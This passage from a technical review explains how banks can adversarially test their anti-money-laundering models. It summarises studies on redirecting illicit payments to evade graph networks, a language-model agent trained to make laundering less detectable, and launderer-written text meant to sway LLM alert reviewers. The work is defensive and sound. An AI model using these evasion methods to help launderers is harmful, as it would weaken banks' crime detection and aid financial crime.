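| 3. Permitted changes | What could a launderer alter? | Only who receives an illicit payment, and the new recipient must also be a criminal account |
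| 4. Attack budget | How much may they alter? | 1% to 50% of illicit payments |
| 5. Data | Whose payments do we use? | Two synthetic datasets, one with about twice the share of illicit payments |
| 6. Search method | How does the attacker look for good changes? | By following the model's gradients |
| 7. Random baseline | How much damage would aimless changes do? | Random recipients under the same limits |
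| 8. Metrics | What counts as damage? | The fall in PR-AUC |
| 9. Stopping rule | When does the search end? | After 100 steps, or after 15 without progress |

The bank should write down all nine before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a tester who finds little could widen the permitted changes until the result looks alarming, or the manager who owns the model could narrow them until it looks safe.

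A test of the model alone shows what retraining might fix. A test of the whole pipeline gives a better estimate of the bank's real losses, because a change that lowers the model's score may still trigger a rule or draw an investigator's attention. It's worth running both. If an attack gets past the model but a rule catches it, that rule matters more than it seemed, and the bank should be cautious about retiring it.

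White-box access is a good starting assumption about the attacker's knowledge. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that real criminals may know and control far less than their attacker does, but argue that this worst case gives a conservative estimate for weaker attackers. If the model withstands this attack, the bank can skip most of the weaker attackers. If it doesn't, the tester should repeat the attack with only what an outside launderer would have, which is the history of their own accounts, without the model's scores. Any feedback in that second test should be as slow and vague as the signals described in the previous section.

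### Changes that a launderer could actually make

A launderer controls payments, but most models score features that the bank calculates from many payments. Attacks designed for images change the model's inputs directly, which makes sense for pixels. The same method applied to a bank's features can produce values that no series of payments could generate.

Suppose an account sends 10 payments in a month, totalling €20,000 and averaging €2,000. An algorithm finds that the model's score would drop if the average were €500 and the other two numbers stayed the same. But 10 payments averaging €500 add up to €5,000, so the algorithm has found a weakness that no launderer could use. Some of the neural-network attacks by Carminati and colleagues, described earlier, had this problem.

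Real feature sets are more interdependent. Östman and colleagues calculate 19 features for each account in each of four 28-day periods, which gives 76 numbers per account. The features include the total, average, median, spread, largest and smallest amounts, the number of different senders and recipients, and how often the customer has changed phone number. Changing the amount of one payment can alter half a dozen of these numbers, but a payment made today can't change any number from an earlier period.

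The way to avoid impossible attacks is to change raw payments and let the bank's own code do the rest:

1. The search proposes a change to one or more payments.
2. The test software rejects it if the payments could not happen. Amounts must be positive and in whole cents, the account must have enough money, and money must arrive before it leaves.
3. The bank's feature code recalculates every affected feature, including those of the recipients.
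4. The model scores the new features, and the search uses the result to choose its next proposal.

Step 3 is slow but important. Heijmans and colleagues point out that redirected payments can change the scores of nearby legitimate payments in the network, even though the attacker never touches them. A test that rescored only the illicit payments would miss any new false alarms.

The feature code must also use only past events. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) calculates its features this way and tests on a later period than it trains on. If a test calculates Monday's features using Friday's payments, the simulated launderer can influence scores in ways that would be impossible in a live system. The launderer must also act without knowing future events. Lunghi and colleagues describe research on attackers who must act as data arrive and can't undo their actions.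 A search that rewrites a whole month of payments with hindsight is therefore stronger than a criminal who has to decide on the 3rd without knowing what will happen on the 20th.

The changes a test should permit depend on the type of model. *TRACK* (2026) contrasts models that average an account's payments before learning with its own method, which processes each payment and keeps the highest value of each learned feature. Extra innocent payments can dilute an average but can't lower a maximum, so a bank whose model relies on averages should allow added payments in its test. Heijmans and colleagues did not allow any, so their test doesn't measure how much harm added payments would do.

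Loose limits on the attacker can badly distort a test's result. In a second experiment, Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker redirect any payment to any account, including payments between honest customers. PR-AUC fell by 39% to 70% when the attacker redirected a tenth of all payments. Redirecting payments at random was enough to reduce it by 19% to 64%. In the smaller high-crime dataset, a tenth of the test payments is about 86,000, more than 50 times the number of illicit payments in the test. The researchers call this setting implausible and use it mainly to justify their stricter one.

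Even the stricter version gives the launderer a lot of freedom, because it treats all 6,357 criminal accounts in that dataset as one group whose members can all send money to each other. A bank could make the test more realistic by dividing the accounts into separate groups and letting each group use only its own. The test should also require the money to reach its intended recipient, since a launderer gains little by avoiding an alert if the money goes to the wrong accomplice.

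### What evasion costs the launderer

Some changes to payments may be harder for a launderer than others, because they require paying fees, waiting longer for the money or finding more accounts. A budget that only counts altered payments does not reflect these differences. In AMLgentex, for example, each laundering account keeps part of what it receives, as Swedish police have observed in real cases, so adding accounts reduces the amount that arrives.

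One way to include this is to give each change a price:

cost = L + vD + wN

Here L is the money lost to fees and accomplices, D is the extra delay in days, N is the number of extra accounts, and v and w are the bank's estimates of what each extra day and each extra account cost the launderer. Suppose a group wants to move €100,000, and investigators put v at €200 and w at €1,000. A change that loses €3,000, takes 10 extra days and needs 2 extra accounts costs €3,000 + €2,000 + €2,000, or 7% of the money. If the test allows at most 5%, the software rejects the change, even if it would evade the model completely.

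These prices are guesses, and past cases can only narrow the range, so it is better to run the test at several limits, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, than to argue about the right one. A model that fails only at 10% is still useful because it makes laundering more expensive, while one that fails at 2% offers little protection.

### Choosing the data

No available dataset has everything the test needs.

| Data | What it offers | What it cannot show |
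|---|---|---|
| The bank's own history | Real customers, features and thresholds | Laundering that nobody noticed, and what happens to money at other banks |
| AMLworld | Complete labels across many banks, from the arrival of criminal money to its spending | How launderers would respond to a particular bank's model |
| SAML-D | 17 types of suspicious activity and 11 normal ones, all labelled | Much about networks, because its accounts are barely connected |
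| AMLgentex | Adjustable behaviour, wrong labels and cash that the bank can't see | Criminals who learn from being caught, or banks with different kinds of customers |

Only the bank's own historical data shows how its model treats its customers. But the illicit payments in that data are mostly those that staff already found suspicious, so an attack that starts from them produces variations on known crimes. Confidentiality is also a problem, since some of the records will reveal which customers the bank has reported.

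Synthetic data have complete labels because a program created the crimes. However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TransXion* that most generators insert laundering from a small set of templates, so models can score well by recognising the templates. The clearest example is SAML-D, on which five graph networks achieved average precision, a common way of estimating PR-AUC, of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.40 to 0.67 on AMLworld. In SAML-D, the largest connected group of accounts on a typical day contains only about 0.09% of those active. A model that has learned the templates may fail badly against an attack that breaks them, or look safe against one that leaves them intact, and neither result would be good evidence about real launderers.

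Chen and colleagues offer their own dataset as an alternative. It covers a year and about 3 million payments, 1 in 653 of them illicit. Each customer has a profile with details such as a person's circumstances or a merchant's type of business. Profiles matter for an adversarial test because a payment that looks ordinary by itself can be odd for a pensioner or a small bakery. Adding the profiles raised the average precision of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, by 0.124.

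AMLworld's generator is not public, so a bank can use the six released datasets but can't simulate new behaviour. Östman and colleagues add that it is unclear how its developers tuned the settings. AMLgentex lets a bank simulate new behaviour, and a bank with access to real payments can adjust the simulator to match them. Its released dataset has 100,000 accounts at 12 banks, and 1,850 of the accounts are involved in laundering. The researchers set the difficulty, aiming for a 98% false-positive rate because banks' rule-based systems reportedly have rates of 90% to 98%. A model's absolute score on this dataset is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform at a bank, but comparing its scores before and after an attack is still useful.

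AMLgentex has a more serious gap for this purpose. Östman and colleagues say it does not model criminals learning from detection and adjusting. A tester would have to add this by running the simulation in rounds and telling the simulated launderers after each round which accounts the bank has closed.

A reasonable compromise is to use the bank's own legitimate payments as the background and insert invented laundering schemes into them. The customers and features are then real, and the tester knows the correct label for every inserted payment. Some of the background payments will be undetected laundering, but at the usual rates there should be too few to change the result much. Another public dataset, SynthAML, can help make the test realistic. It is fitted to statistics from the Danish bank Spar Nord and includes 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts.

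### Searching for changes, and making them at random

The right search method depends on the model and on what the attacker knows. A neural network has gradients, which show how a small change in each input would alter the score. Heijmans and colleagues assign each illicit payment a probability of changing recipient, and assign a probability to each possible new recipient. Their program adjusts these probabilities step by step to do the most damage. A payment is either redirected or not, so the program then draws 50 complete sets of changes and keeps the most harmful one. With a budget of 20% in the smaller high-crime dataset, each set redirects 322 of the 1,611 illicit test payments.

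Gradient-based methods don't work directly on tree ensembles. A tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The tester can instead try many changes and keep those that lower the score, or search on a neural network that approximates the model and check the results on the real one. Some of the search methods that Lunghi and colleagues review need the model's scores, while others need only its decisions. A test that simulates an outside attacker should not use a method that needs scores.

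Chen and colleagues trained a language-model agent to make the changes. For each edit to a laundering pattern, the agent earned a reward of

R = R_validity + λ(S_before − S_after)

where S measures how well a detector performs, R_validity penalises edits that make no sense, and λ sets the balance between the two. The training mattered. When an untrained agent edited the AMLworld data, XGBoost's average precision rose from 0.376 to 0.401, so the illicit payments had become slightly easier to find. The trained agent reduced it to 0.328. A bank that asks a language model to "make these payments less suspicious" and sees no harm may simply have a poor attacker.

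The random baseline prevents the opposite mistake of crediting the search with damage that any change would have caused. It must follow the same rules as the search. Heijmans and colleagues' random attacker redirects the same number of illicit payments among the same criminal accounts as the search does, and keeps the most damaging of 50 attempts. If only the search could choose from 50, part of its advantage would come from having more tries.

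The search for attacks should also take the bank's other defences into account. In a separate experiment on simpler synthetic networks, Heijmans and colleagues penalised changes to the number of two- and three-account loops, a statistic that a bank might monitor. A small penalty kept the number of loops much closer to the original, and the attack remained almost as harmful. Counting loops would therefore have done very little to help a bank notice the tampering. The researchers warn that other statistics might still reveal the attack.

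If a search finds no weaknesses, the bank needs to check that the search works. One check is to plant a weakness in a copy of the model, for example by making it ignore all payments in one currency, and see whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, the search is probably too weak to test the real model. The stopping rule also affects whether a search finds anything. Heijmans and colleagues stop after 15 steps without progress, but not before step 10. A bank can choose other numbers, as long as it gives every version of the model the same amount of search. Otherwise, a new version may seem more robust only because its search stopped sooner.

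### A worked example

Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are illicit, and its investigators can review 5,000 alerts. The tester scores the payments three times: unchanged, after random changes, and after changes found by a search within the same budget. Each time, the bank reviews the 5,000 payments with the highest scores.

| | Unchanged | Random changes | Searched changes |
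|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments caught | 700 | 650 | 420 |
| Recall at alert capacity | 70% | 65% | 42% |
| Evasion rate | 30% | 35% | 58% |
| Precision | 14% | 13% | 8.4% |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 4,300 | 4,350 | 4,580 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.54% | 99.53% | 99.48% |

The searched attack cuts the number of cases the model catches from 700 to 420, a 40% drop. Random changes account for 50 of the 280 lost cases, so the other 230 reflect what the attacker learned about the model. If random changes had left only 430 catches, the search would have removed just 10 more. The model would then perform badly on any departure from past cases, and the bank should look at the model's features and training examples before worrying about skilled attackers.

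Accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points, which would not raise concern in a management report. As with the IBM data in the first section, legitimate payments dominate the figure, and the model still classifies nearly all 999,000 of them correctly. For data this unbalanced, Chen and colleagues recommend PR-AUC and precision@K, the precision among the K highest-scoring payments. The precision in the table is precision@K with K set to 5,000.

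The average can also hide which crimes the model misses. If the 1,000 illicit payments came from 50 schemes of 20 payments each, the 420 payments caught might be spread over all 50 schemes, giving investigators a lead on each one. Or the model might catch every payment in 21 schemes and none in the other 29, which would be much worse for the bank even though recall is 42% in both cases. A test report should therefore give the share of schemes with at least one alert, as well as the number and total value of the payments missed.

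The number of schemes also affects how far the bank can trust the figure. If the 1,000 payments were independent, the standard error of the 42% would be about 1.6 percentage points. If the model catches or misses each scheme as a whole, there are only 50 independent results, and the standard error is about 7 points. A difference of 5 points between two versions of the model could then easily be due to chance. Repeating the attack with different random starting points, as Heijmans and colleagues did three times for each budget, shows how much the search itself varies, but it doesn't make up for having too few schemes.

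### When language models review the alerts

Some banks are considering language models for triage, the first review of an alert, which either dismisses it or passes it on. A test has to cover both the detection model and the reviewer, because the recall of the whole pipeline is the product of their recall rates. Suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses 20% of the illicit payments it sees. Of the 700 caught in the example, 560 would reach a human investigator. If the attack also made the altered payments look more innocent to the reviewer, and it dismissed 40%, only 252 of the 420 caught after the attack would reach an investigator. Recall would drop from 56% to about 25%, a larger relative loss than a test of the detection model alone would show.

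Current models make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, December 2026) reports how 14 models performed on a benchmark from Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks. To pass a case, a model had to correctly decide whether to escalate the alert and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra 34%.

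The models reached the same decision as human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also had adequate reasoning and documentation. The average pass rate was 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties, and in 24 of the 79 cases no model passed. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity. For 11 of the 14, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than misreading the data. Bretton has a commercial interest in the subject, and analysts can be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure.

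A smaller exercise points to the same conclusion. Cove Labs, whose business is evaluating AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. O'Donoghue (2026) reports in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* that even the best model gave the wrong risk rating about a third of the time.

Neither exercise was adversarial, but they give a bank some idea of how triage performs on ordinary cases, which is where an attack would start. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) suggests a useful test that makes small, plausible changes to the evidence and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. Removing the only suspicious payment from a file should make the model treat the case as less suspicious, but changing the customer's middle name should not. A model that fails either check may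 be writing convincing reasons for a decision it reached some other way.

A language model also reads text that a launderer can write, such as the reference on a payment or an answer to a bank's question. The test should include text written to reassure or instruct the model, and the bank should count how often this changes the model's decision. Each case should be run several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. When comparing models, the tester should keep everything else the same. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace money on blockchains, does this by fixing the instructions, tools and input format and varying only the language model.

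### Running the test safely

A successful test produces a list of payments that the bank's monitoring would miss. That list is more useful to a criminal than the model file, because a criminal with only the file would still have to search for those payments.

The developers of public simulators face a milder version of this problem. Östman and colleagues consider the risk from AMLgentex minimal, partly because criminals can't see a bank's real model, thresholds or customers. Chen and colleagues published how they trained their agent but withheld details of any institution's rules. A bank testing its own system can't rely on Östman and colleagues' argument, because its test contains the information that criminals normally can't see.

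The test should run on an isolated system with no connection to live payments. The copy of the model on that system needs its own encryption key, and the bank should delete the copy when the test ends. The bank should not send real money through live accounts as an experiment, because investigators would waste time on the alerts and might report an innocent colleague to the authorities.

Fewer people should have access to the results than to the model. The few who will repair the weakness need full details of the test payments that evaded the model. Managers need the rates, the budget and the kind of feature involved, but not the payments. The bank has to keep the full examples until it has retested the repaired model, so it should encrypt them and log who opens them.

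The people who built the model shouldn't decide whether it passed. They know it best and can help with the feature code, but they may overlook the same laundering methods it misses and have a reason to prefer a mild attack. A separate team in the bank can run the test, or an outside firm can do it on the bank's premises. Outsiders bring fresh ideas, but they also learn what the bank misses, so a contract should bar them from reusing the findings elsewhere. If the test uses real reported cases, the testers must be legally allowed to see them.

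## What adversarial tests have found

In published tests, attackers who can study a model usually do much more damage than attackers who can't, although the gap depends on how much they are allowed to change. In the most detailed test on laundering data, redirecting illicit payments among criminal accounts cut a graph network's PR-AUC by up to about 20%, and training on attacked examples prevented much of that loss. All the experiments below that attack a laundering model use simulated payments. The one experiment on real Bitcoin transfers does not test evasion. The only tests of systems in use come from a UK regulator and concern sanctions lists.

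### Models that read payment histories

The first experiments attacked neural networks that process a customer's payments in order. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) used real payment histories from three financial institutions. Two of the models predicted the customer's age group, one predicted whether the customer would leave the bank, and one predicted loan default, so none of them was meant to detect crime.

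The researchers trained the target model on 65% of the data and gave the attacker, who could not see the target, a substitute trained on the other 35%. The attacker looked for changes that altered the substitute's predictions and then tried them on the target. When both models were the same type of network, adding two payments to the end of each history changed the target's prediction for up to 88% of customers in one age dataset and 45% in the customer-churn dataset. Adding six payments changed 56% of the loan predictions.

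The meaning of these percentages depends on how the paper's main measure is defined. The text defines it as the share of customers the model still classifies correctly after the attack, but the formula gives the share whose classification stays the same. The formula seems right, because some scores after an attack are higher than the model's original accuracy. The paper also says about two changes can fool a model at least 80% of the time, but its black-box results support this for only one of the four datasets.

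Fursov and colleagues report that attacks became much weaker when the substitute model was a different type of network from the target, but their figures are more mixed. For one attack that added payments, the share of the model's answers that changed fell from 75% to 18% on one age dataset but rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on the other three datasets. A bank therefore can't assume that an unusual choice of model will protect it.

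The main comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much harm two randomly chosen extra payments would have done. Including about 15,000 attacked examples in the training data made a model robust to most of the attacks. A separate detector was right 97% to 100% of the time when the attacker had added payments at the end, but only 42% to 66% of the time against an attack that replaced payments with plausible alternatives. Guessing would score 50%.

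### A competition between attackers and defenders

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Natekin and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which teams attacked and defended models that predict loan defaults. The data covered a year of anonymised payments, with at least 300 per customer, and attackers could change up to ten of each customer's payments. In the attack track, 58 participants submitted 649 solutions.

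The organisers measured the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5. With full access to a neural network, the best attackers took about two weeks to reduce its score to about 0.2, so it usually ranked a defaulter as safer than a customer who repaid. In a later round, the ten best attackers attacked the ten best defenders' models without seeing them. Even the stronger attacks lowered the score by only about 0.05 on average.

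The researchers then ran their own experiments on the same kind of data. They designed attacks using one model and tested them on others.

| Model | No attack | Random changes | Attack designed on the neural network | Attack designed on the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Mix of five boosted models | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.535 |
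| Boosted mix with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

Random changes did little harm to any of the models, so almost all the damage came from the attacker's search. In the table, a single boosted model did as badly as the neural network when the attack was designed on it, and held up only against attacks designed on a different model. This supports a narrower claim than Zaytsev and colleagues' conclusion that boosted trees are much more robust than neural networks.

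The mixed models did better partly because three of the five models in the larger mix ignored every feature that an attacker could change. Ignoring those features weakens detection when there is no attack, since a model that used only features an attacker could not change scored 0.688, against 0.742 for the ordinary boosted model. The last model in the table, which was the most robust, also benefited from a filter that removed suspicious payments before scoring. However, the researchers had trained the filter on a selection of attacks, so it might do worse against a new one.

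Zaytsev and colleagues say hiding the model is the strongest defence, but secrecy gave much less protection in Carminati and colleagues' experiment on bank transfers. The attackers in that experiment wrote new payments to resemble the victim's usual ones, whereas the competitors in Zaytsev and colleagues' study had to overturn a prediction by changing ten payments in a history of hundreds. The FRAUD-RLA attack also created new payments, and it got nearly all of them past a neural network without access to the network's weights. Secrecy may therefore help more when old payments dominate the score than when the bank judges each new payment separately.

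Later researchers made the tests more like money laundering. They attacked models that detect illicit payments and let the attacker rearrange payments among a group of accounts, since a laundering scheme usually involves several.

### Why parallel payments defeated earlier attacks

Two accounts often have several payments between them. In the IBM laundering data, more than half of the pairs in which one account pays another have multiple payments in that direction, and those pairs account for over 91% of all payments. Earlier attacks on graph networks couldn't handle multiple payments between the same two accounts.

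Those attacks represent a network as an adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for each account and a 1 wherever one account pays another. Heijmans (2026) explains in *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* that this merges all the payments between two accounts into a single connection and loses their separate amounts, dates and currencies. Changing the 1 to a 0 removes the whole relationship. If a launderer sends an accomplice ten payments and redirects one of them, the matrix cannot show it.

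Heijmans and colleagues solved the problem by instead using an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. In the invented example below, A pays B twice and B pays C once.

| Account | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each column, −1 marks the sender and +1 marks the recipient. The two payments from A to B now have separate columns, so an attack can redirect one without changing the other.

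The program searches by adjusting probabilities. Suppose payment 2 has a 40% chance of moving and, if it moves, a 75% chance of going to C and a 25% chance of going to D. Its column becomes −1 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. In general, the original recipient's entry is 1 − p, where p is the chance that the payment moves, and each other account's entry is pQ, where Q is the chance that the account is chosen if the payment moves.

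A graph network passes information about each payment to the accounts at both ends. Heijmans and colleagues rewrote this step as multiplication by the incidence matrix, so in the example B receives 60% of the information about payment 2 and C receives 30%. If C's share rises slightly, the model's scores also change slightly, and calculus gives the size of that change for every matrix entry at once. Because the network's structure is differentiable in this sense, the program can shift the probabilities in whichever direction causes more errors, while keeping the expected number of redirected payments within the attack budget.

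Considering every possible recipient for every payment at once would take too much memory. The smaller high-crime IBM dataset has 5,078,345 payments and 515,088 accounts, which makes about 2.6 trillion combinations. The program instead works on a random block of payments and recipients at a time, and regularly replaces the least useful part of the block. When the program can move only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts, the test data has 1,611 payments and 6,357 accounts, which makes about 10 million combinations, few enough to consider together.

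### What the plausibility term preserves

To make their attack harder to notice, Heijmans and colleagues penalised changes to the number of short loops, in which money passes through two or three accounts and returns to where it started. The attack maximises the damage to the model minus λ times this penalty, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The program counts loops using the adjacency matrix A, which it can calculate from the incidence matrix. Multiplying A by itself counts the two-step routes from each account to every other, and the diagonal of the result counts the routes that lead back to the start. If X pays Y and Y pays X, the diagonal entries add up to 2 because the same loop is counted once from each account, so the program divides the sum by 2. For loops of three accounts, it multiplies three copies of A together and divides the diagonal's sum by 3. It treats several payments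 from one account to another as a single link, so repeated payments don't create extra loops. The researchers stopped at three accounts because this method overcounts longer loops by including routes that visit the same account twice.

On artificial networks, a small penalty weakened the attack by less than one percentage point of PR-AUC. The penalty preserves only the total number of loops, not which accounts form them, how much money moves through them or how quickly it returns. The researchers didn't use the penalty in their laundering tests, so those results don't show how well an attack would work if it also had to keep the loops unchanged.

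### Results on artificial patterns

In their first set of tests, Heijmans and colleagues trained a graph network to recognise 11 patterns in artificial payment networks. Each payment network had 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The patterns included loops of two to six accounts and accounts that collect money from many others. Real laundering can produce such patterns, but the payment networks contained no simulated criminals. The attacker knew everything about the model and could redirect any payment.

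| Model | Average PR-AUC, no attack | Average PR-AUC, 10% of payments redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 80% |
| Trained on attacked examples | About 99% | About 88% |

The attack did more harm than random redirection for almost every pattern, especially the longer loops. For loops of five and six accounts, PR-AUC fell from nearly perfect to below 60%. It barely changed for two other patterns, because they depend on the payments an account sends and the attack altered only the recipients. The average drop across all eleven patterns was 19 points, or about 23 points across the other nine if those two stayed at 99%.

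Adversarial training recovered almost half of the loss, and the strength of the attacks used in training made little difference. A model trained on networks with 0.5% of payments redirected scored 87.6% under the 10% attack, while the best score for any strength of training attack was 88.2%. Each score is an average of nine runs, three attacks on each of three trained models, and varies by about half a point or less.

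The fall from 99% to 80% may exaggerate the model's mistakes, because the formulas compare its answers with the original labels. Redirecting a payment can break the loop that a label describes, and a model that correctly stopped reporting the loop would then be scored as wrong. The laundering tests don't have this problem, because a redirected criminal payment is still criminal.

### Results on simulated laundering

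Heijmans and colleagues ran the laundering tests on IBM's two smaller datasets, under the stricter rules from the previous section. The attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts, so the budget was a share of illicit payments rather than of all payments.

At the largest budget, 50%, the attack reduced PR-AUC by up to about 20%. This is a relative loss, so a PR-AUC of 60% would fall to 48%. At budgets of up to 5%, or about 80 of the 1,611 illicit payments in the high-crime test data, the loss was below 5% on both datasets. Random changes under the same rules did much less harm than the attack at the larger budgets, but at 1% the attack was not consistently more harmful.

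A launderer would therefore have to reorganise much of a scheme to weaken this model substantially. This is reassuring only about attacks that redirect payments, because the test does not cover changes to amounts or dates. Heijmans and colleagues warn that a model trained only against redirection may still be vulnerable to such changes. A bank also cannot tell from a fall in PR-AUC how many more illicit payments its own 500 or 5,000 daily alerts would miss.

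The results varied between models. The figures above are for Multi-GIN, a graph network that adds up the information from an account's payments. The researchers also attacked Multi-PNA, which combines the average, smallest and largest values and their spread. At the 50% budget, Multi-PNA lost only about 3% on the high-crime dataset, compared with 2% from random changes, but about 24% on the low-crime dataset, compared with 4%. Tests on the high-crime dataset alone would have made it look almost immune.

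Adversarial training worked better here than on the artificial patterns. The researchers continued training the standard model on data in which the attack had redirected 20% of the illicit payments. Even when the attacker redirected 50%, the new model lost only about as much performance as the standard model lost to random changes. Training against a 10% attack gave weaker protection on the high-crime dataset at every attack level tested.

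The defence had little effect on performance without an attack. PR-AUC changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose for the models trained against the 20% attack. When the researchers instead trained models against the unrealistic attacker described in the previous section, who could redirect anyone's payments, PR-AUC without an attack fell by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the model trained this way did worse than the standard one unless the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trains its model against unrealistic attacks may therefore catch less real crime.

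These results are worst-case in some respects, because the attacker knew the model's weights, all the payments and the correct labels. The set of criminal accounts also included some whose first illicit payment came during the test period. The results may be too optimistic in other respects, because the payments are simulated and the researchers tested the defence only against the search method they had used in training.

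The laundering results also come from one trained model of each kind per dataset, which the researchers attacked three times. The reported spread therefore includes variation in the search but not variation between training runs. A difference as small as 1.3 points could come from chance in training, so it is safer to say that the defence had no large effect on normal performance than that it improved it.

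### An attacker who knows nothing about the model

In *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations*, a bachelor's thesis also from Delft, Clark (2025) tested a much less informed attacker, who controls the laundering accounts but can't see the model or its scores. The attacker therefore makes random changes within set rules and doesn't search for the most damaging ones. The changes alter the shape of the laundering network and can add accounts and payments, but they keep the money's starting point and destination roughly the same. Clark used the high-crime IBM dataset and two versions of another graph network, which combine payment information in much the same ways as Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA.

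Clark produced 78 altered versions of the test data and ran both models on each. The table shows the results for a combination of two kinds of change. F1 combines precision and recall into a score that is high only if both are high.

| Measure | GIN, original | GIN, altered | PNA, original | PNA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 73.3% | 56.5% | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 42.7% | 70.0% | 47.2% |
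| Precision | 75.3% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |

Recall fell sharply, so a launderer may be able to evade much of a model's detection without knowing anything about the model. Precision rose despite the attack, probably because the altered data contained about 2.6 times as many illicit payments.

Suppose the original data had 1,000 illicit payments. GIN would catch 714 of them and raise 234 false alarms. With 2,592 illicit payments and a recall of 42.7%, it would catch 1,108. If false alarms stayed at 234, precision would rise to 82.6%, close to the 83.5% that Clark reports. Precision rose because the data contained more illicit payments, not because the model got better at avoiding false alarms.

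The same effect explains why one kind of change, used alone, raised GIN's F1 from 73.3% to as much as 79.2% elsewhere in the thesis. Recall hardly moved, from 71.4% to 71.0%, though Clark interprets the higher F1 as a slight improvement in performance. By the calculation above, the extra illicit payments alone would give a precision of 89.5%, and Clark reports 89.6%. For PNA, F1 rose slightly even though recall dropped from 70.0% to 65.4%, meaning the model missed a larger share of illicit payments. A bank whose test adds or removes illicit payments should therefore report recall separately and not rely on F1.

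In the example, the model catches 1,108 payments after the changes, compared with 714 before, so investigators might have more leads. But neither F1 nor recall shows whether they would miss some schemes completely.

Clark's attack looks about as harmful as the optimised one, with a relative fall in F1 of 23% for GIN and 19% for PNA. But the two tests are hard to compare, because Clark's attacker could add accounts and payments, and the combined changes affected about 85% of the laundering payments. The thesis also leaves out what the changes would cost a launderer. The program creates new accounts as needed, without passing identity checks or paying accomplices. These accounts have no ordinary customers or bills, which alone might make a real bank suspicious.

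The results for each setting vary little between runs, but every run used the same two trained models. Clark notes that this type of network's scores vary much more when researchers train a new model each time, which is another reason for caution about Heijmans and colleagues' use of a single model per dataset.

### Attacks that carry over to another kind of model

A launderer without access to a bank's model might still design an attack on a different model and then use it against the bank's. Chen and colleagues tested this on IBM's data with the language-model agent described in the previous section. They trained the agent to make laundering harder for a tree-based model to detect, then measured the effect on Multi-GIN by average precision, which is close to PR-AUC.

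| Edits to the laundering payments | Multi-GIN's average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| By an untrained agent | 0.538 |
| By an agent trained with the study's usual detector | 0.512 |
| By an agent trained against a tree-based detector | 0.430 |

The attack designed on trees reduced the graph network's score by about a third. In Zaytsev and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an attack designed on boosted trees hardly affected a neural network. One possible reason for the difference is that their attacker could change only ten payments in a long history, while Chen and colleagues' agent could reshape whole laundering schemes. That freedom may have let the agent find schemes that any model would rate as less suspicious, instead of exploiting one model's quirks.

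The untrained agent is a rough baseline, and it caused most of the damage that the agent trained with the usual detector did. For XGBoost, however, the untrained agent's edits made detection slightly easier (see the previous section). A baseline measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, so a bank that tests several models should test random changes on each one.

Chen and colleagues present the edited data as a harder benchmark but don't make clear whether they retrained the detectors on it. If they didn't, the results measure how well the edited payments evade a fixed model. If they did, the detectors performed poorly even after training on similar examples, which would be worse for a bank that hopes to solve the problem by retraining.

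### Cryptocurrency data

Bitcoin payments are public, so researchers can study real transfers without a bank's permission. The most widely used data come from the blockchain analytics company Elliptic, which labelled a minority of 203,769 transactions as licit or illicit. A later version, Elliptic++, adds more than 822,000 wallet addresses.

Li and Laux (2026) ran what they call a fragility test on this data in *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*. They trained models to estimate how likely each unlabelled address was to be illicit. They then looked for chains of payments that led from an illicit address, through unlabelled ones, to a legitimate address, and removed the riskiest intermediaries step by step. A substantial share of the chains disappeared because the money had no other route.

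The result suggests that blocking a few addresses could disrupt a lot of laundering, but it doesn't show how well a detector resists evasion, because the launderers in the test never respond. In practice, they could create new addresses within minutes and send the money through those. The model selected the removed addresses as suspects, but nobody confirmed that their owners were criminals.

Anyone planning an evasion test on this data should first check for leakage, where a model learns from information it wouldn't have in real use. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) warns that leakage casts doubt on the accuracy reported for both datasets. Li and Laux cite Safar and colleagues, who found that some features that supposedly describe one transaction also contain information from other times or about the addresses involved.

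Li and Laux describe an older experiment that shows how misleading such features can be. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise addresses belonging to cryptocurrency exchanges. Its F1 score was 0.997 when three of its features came from a list of known exchanges, and 0.82 without them. The version with those features did poorly on addresses outside the list.

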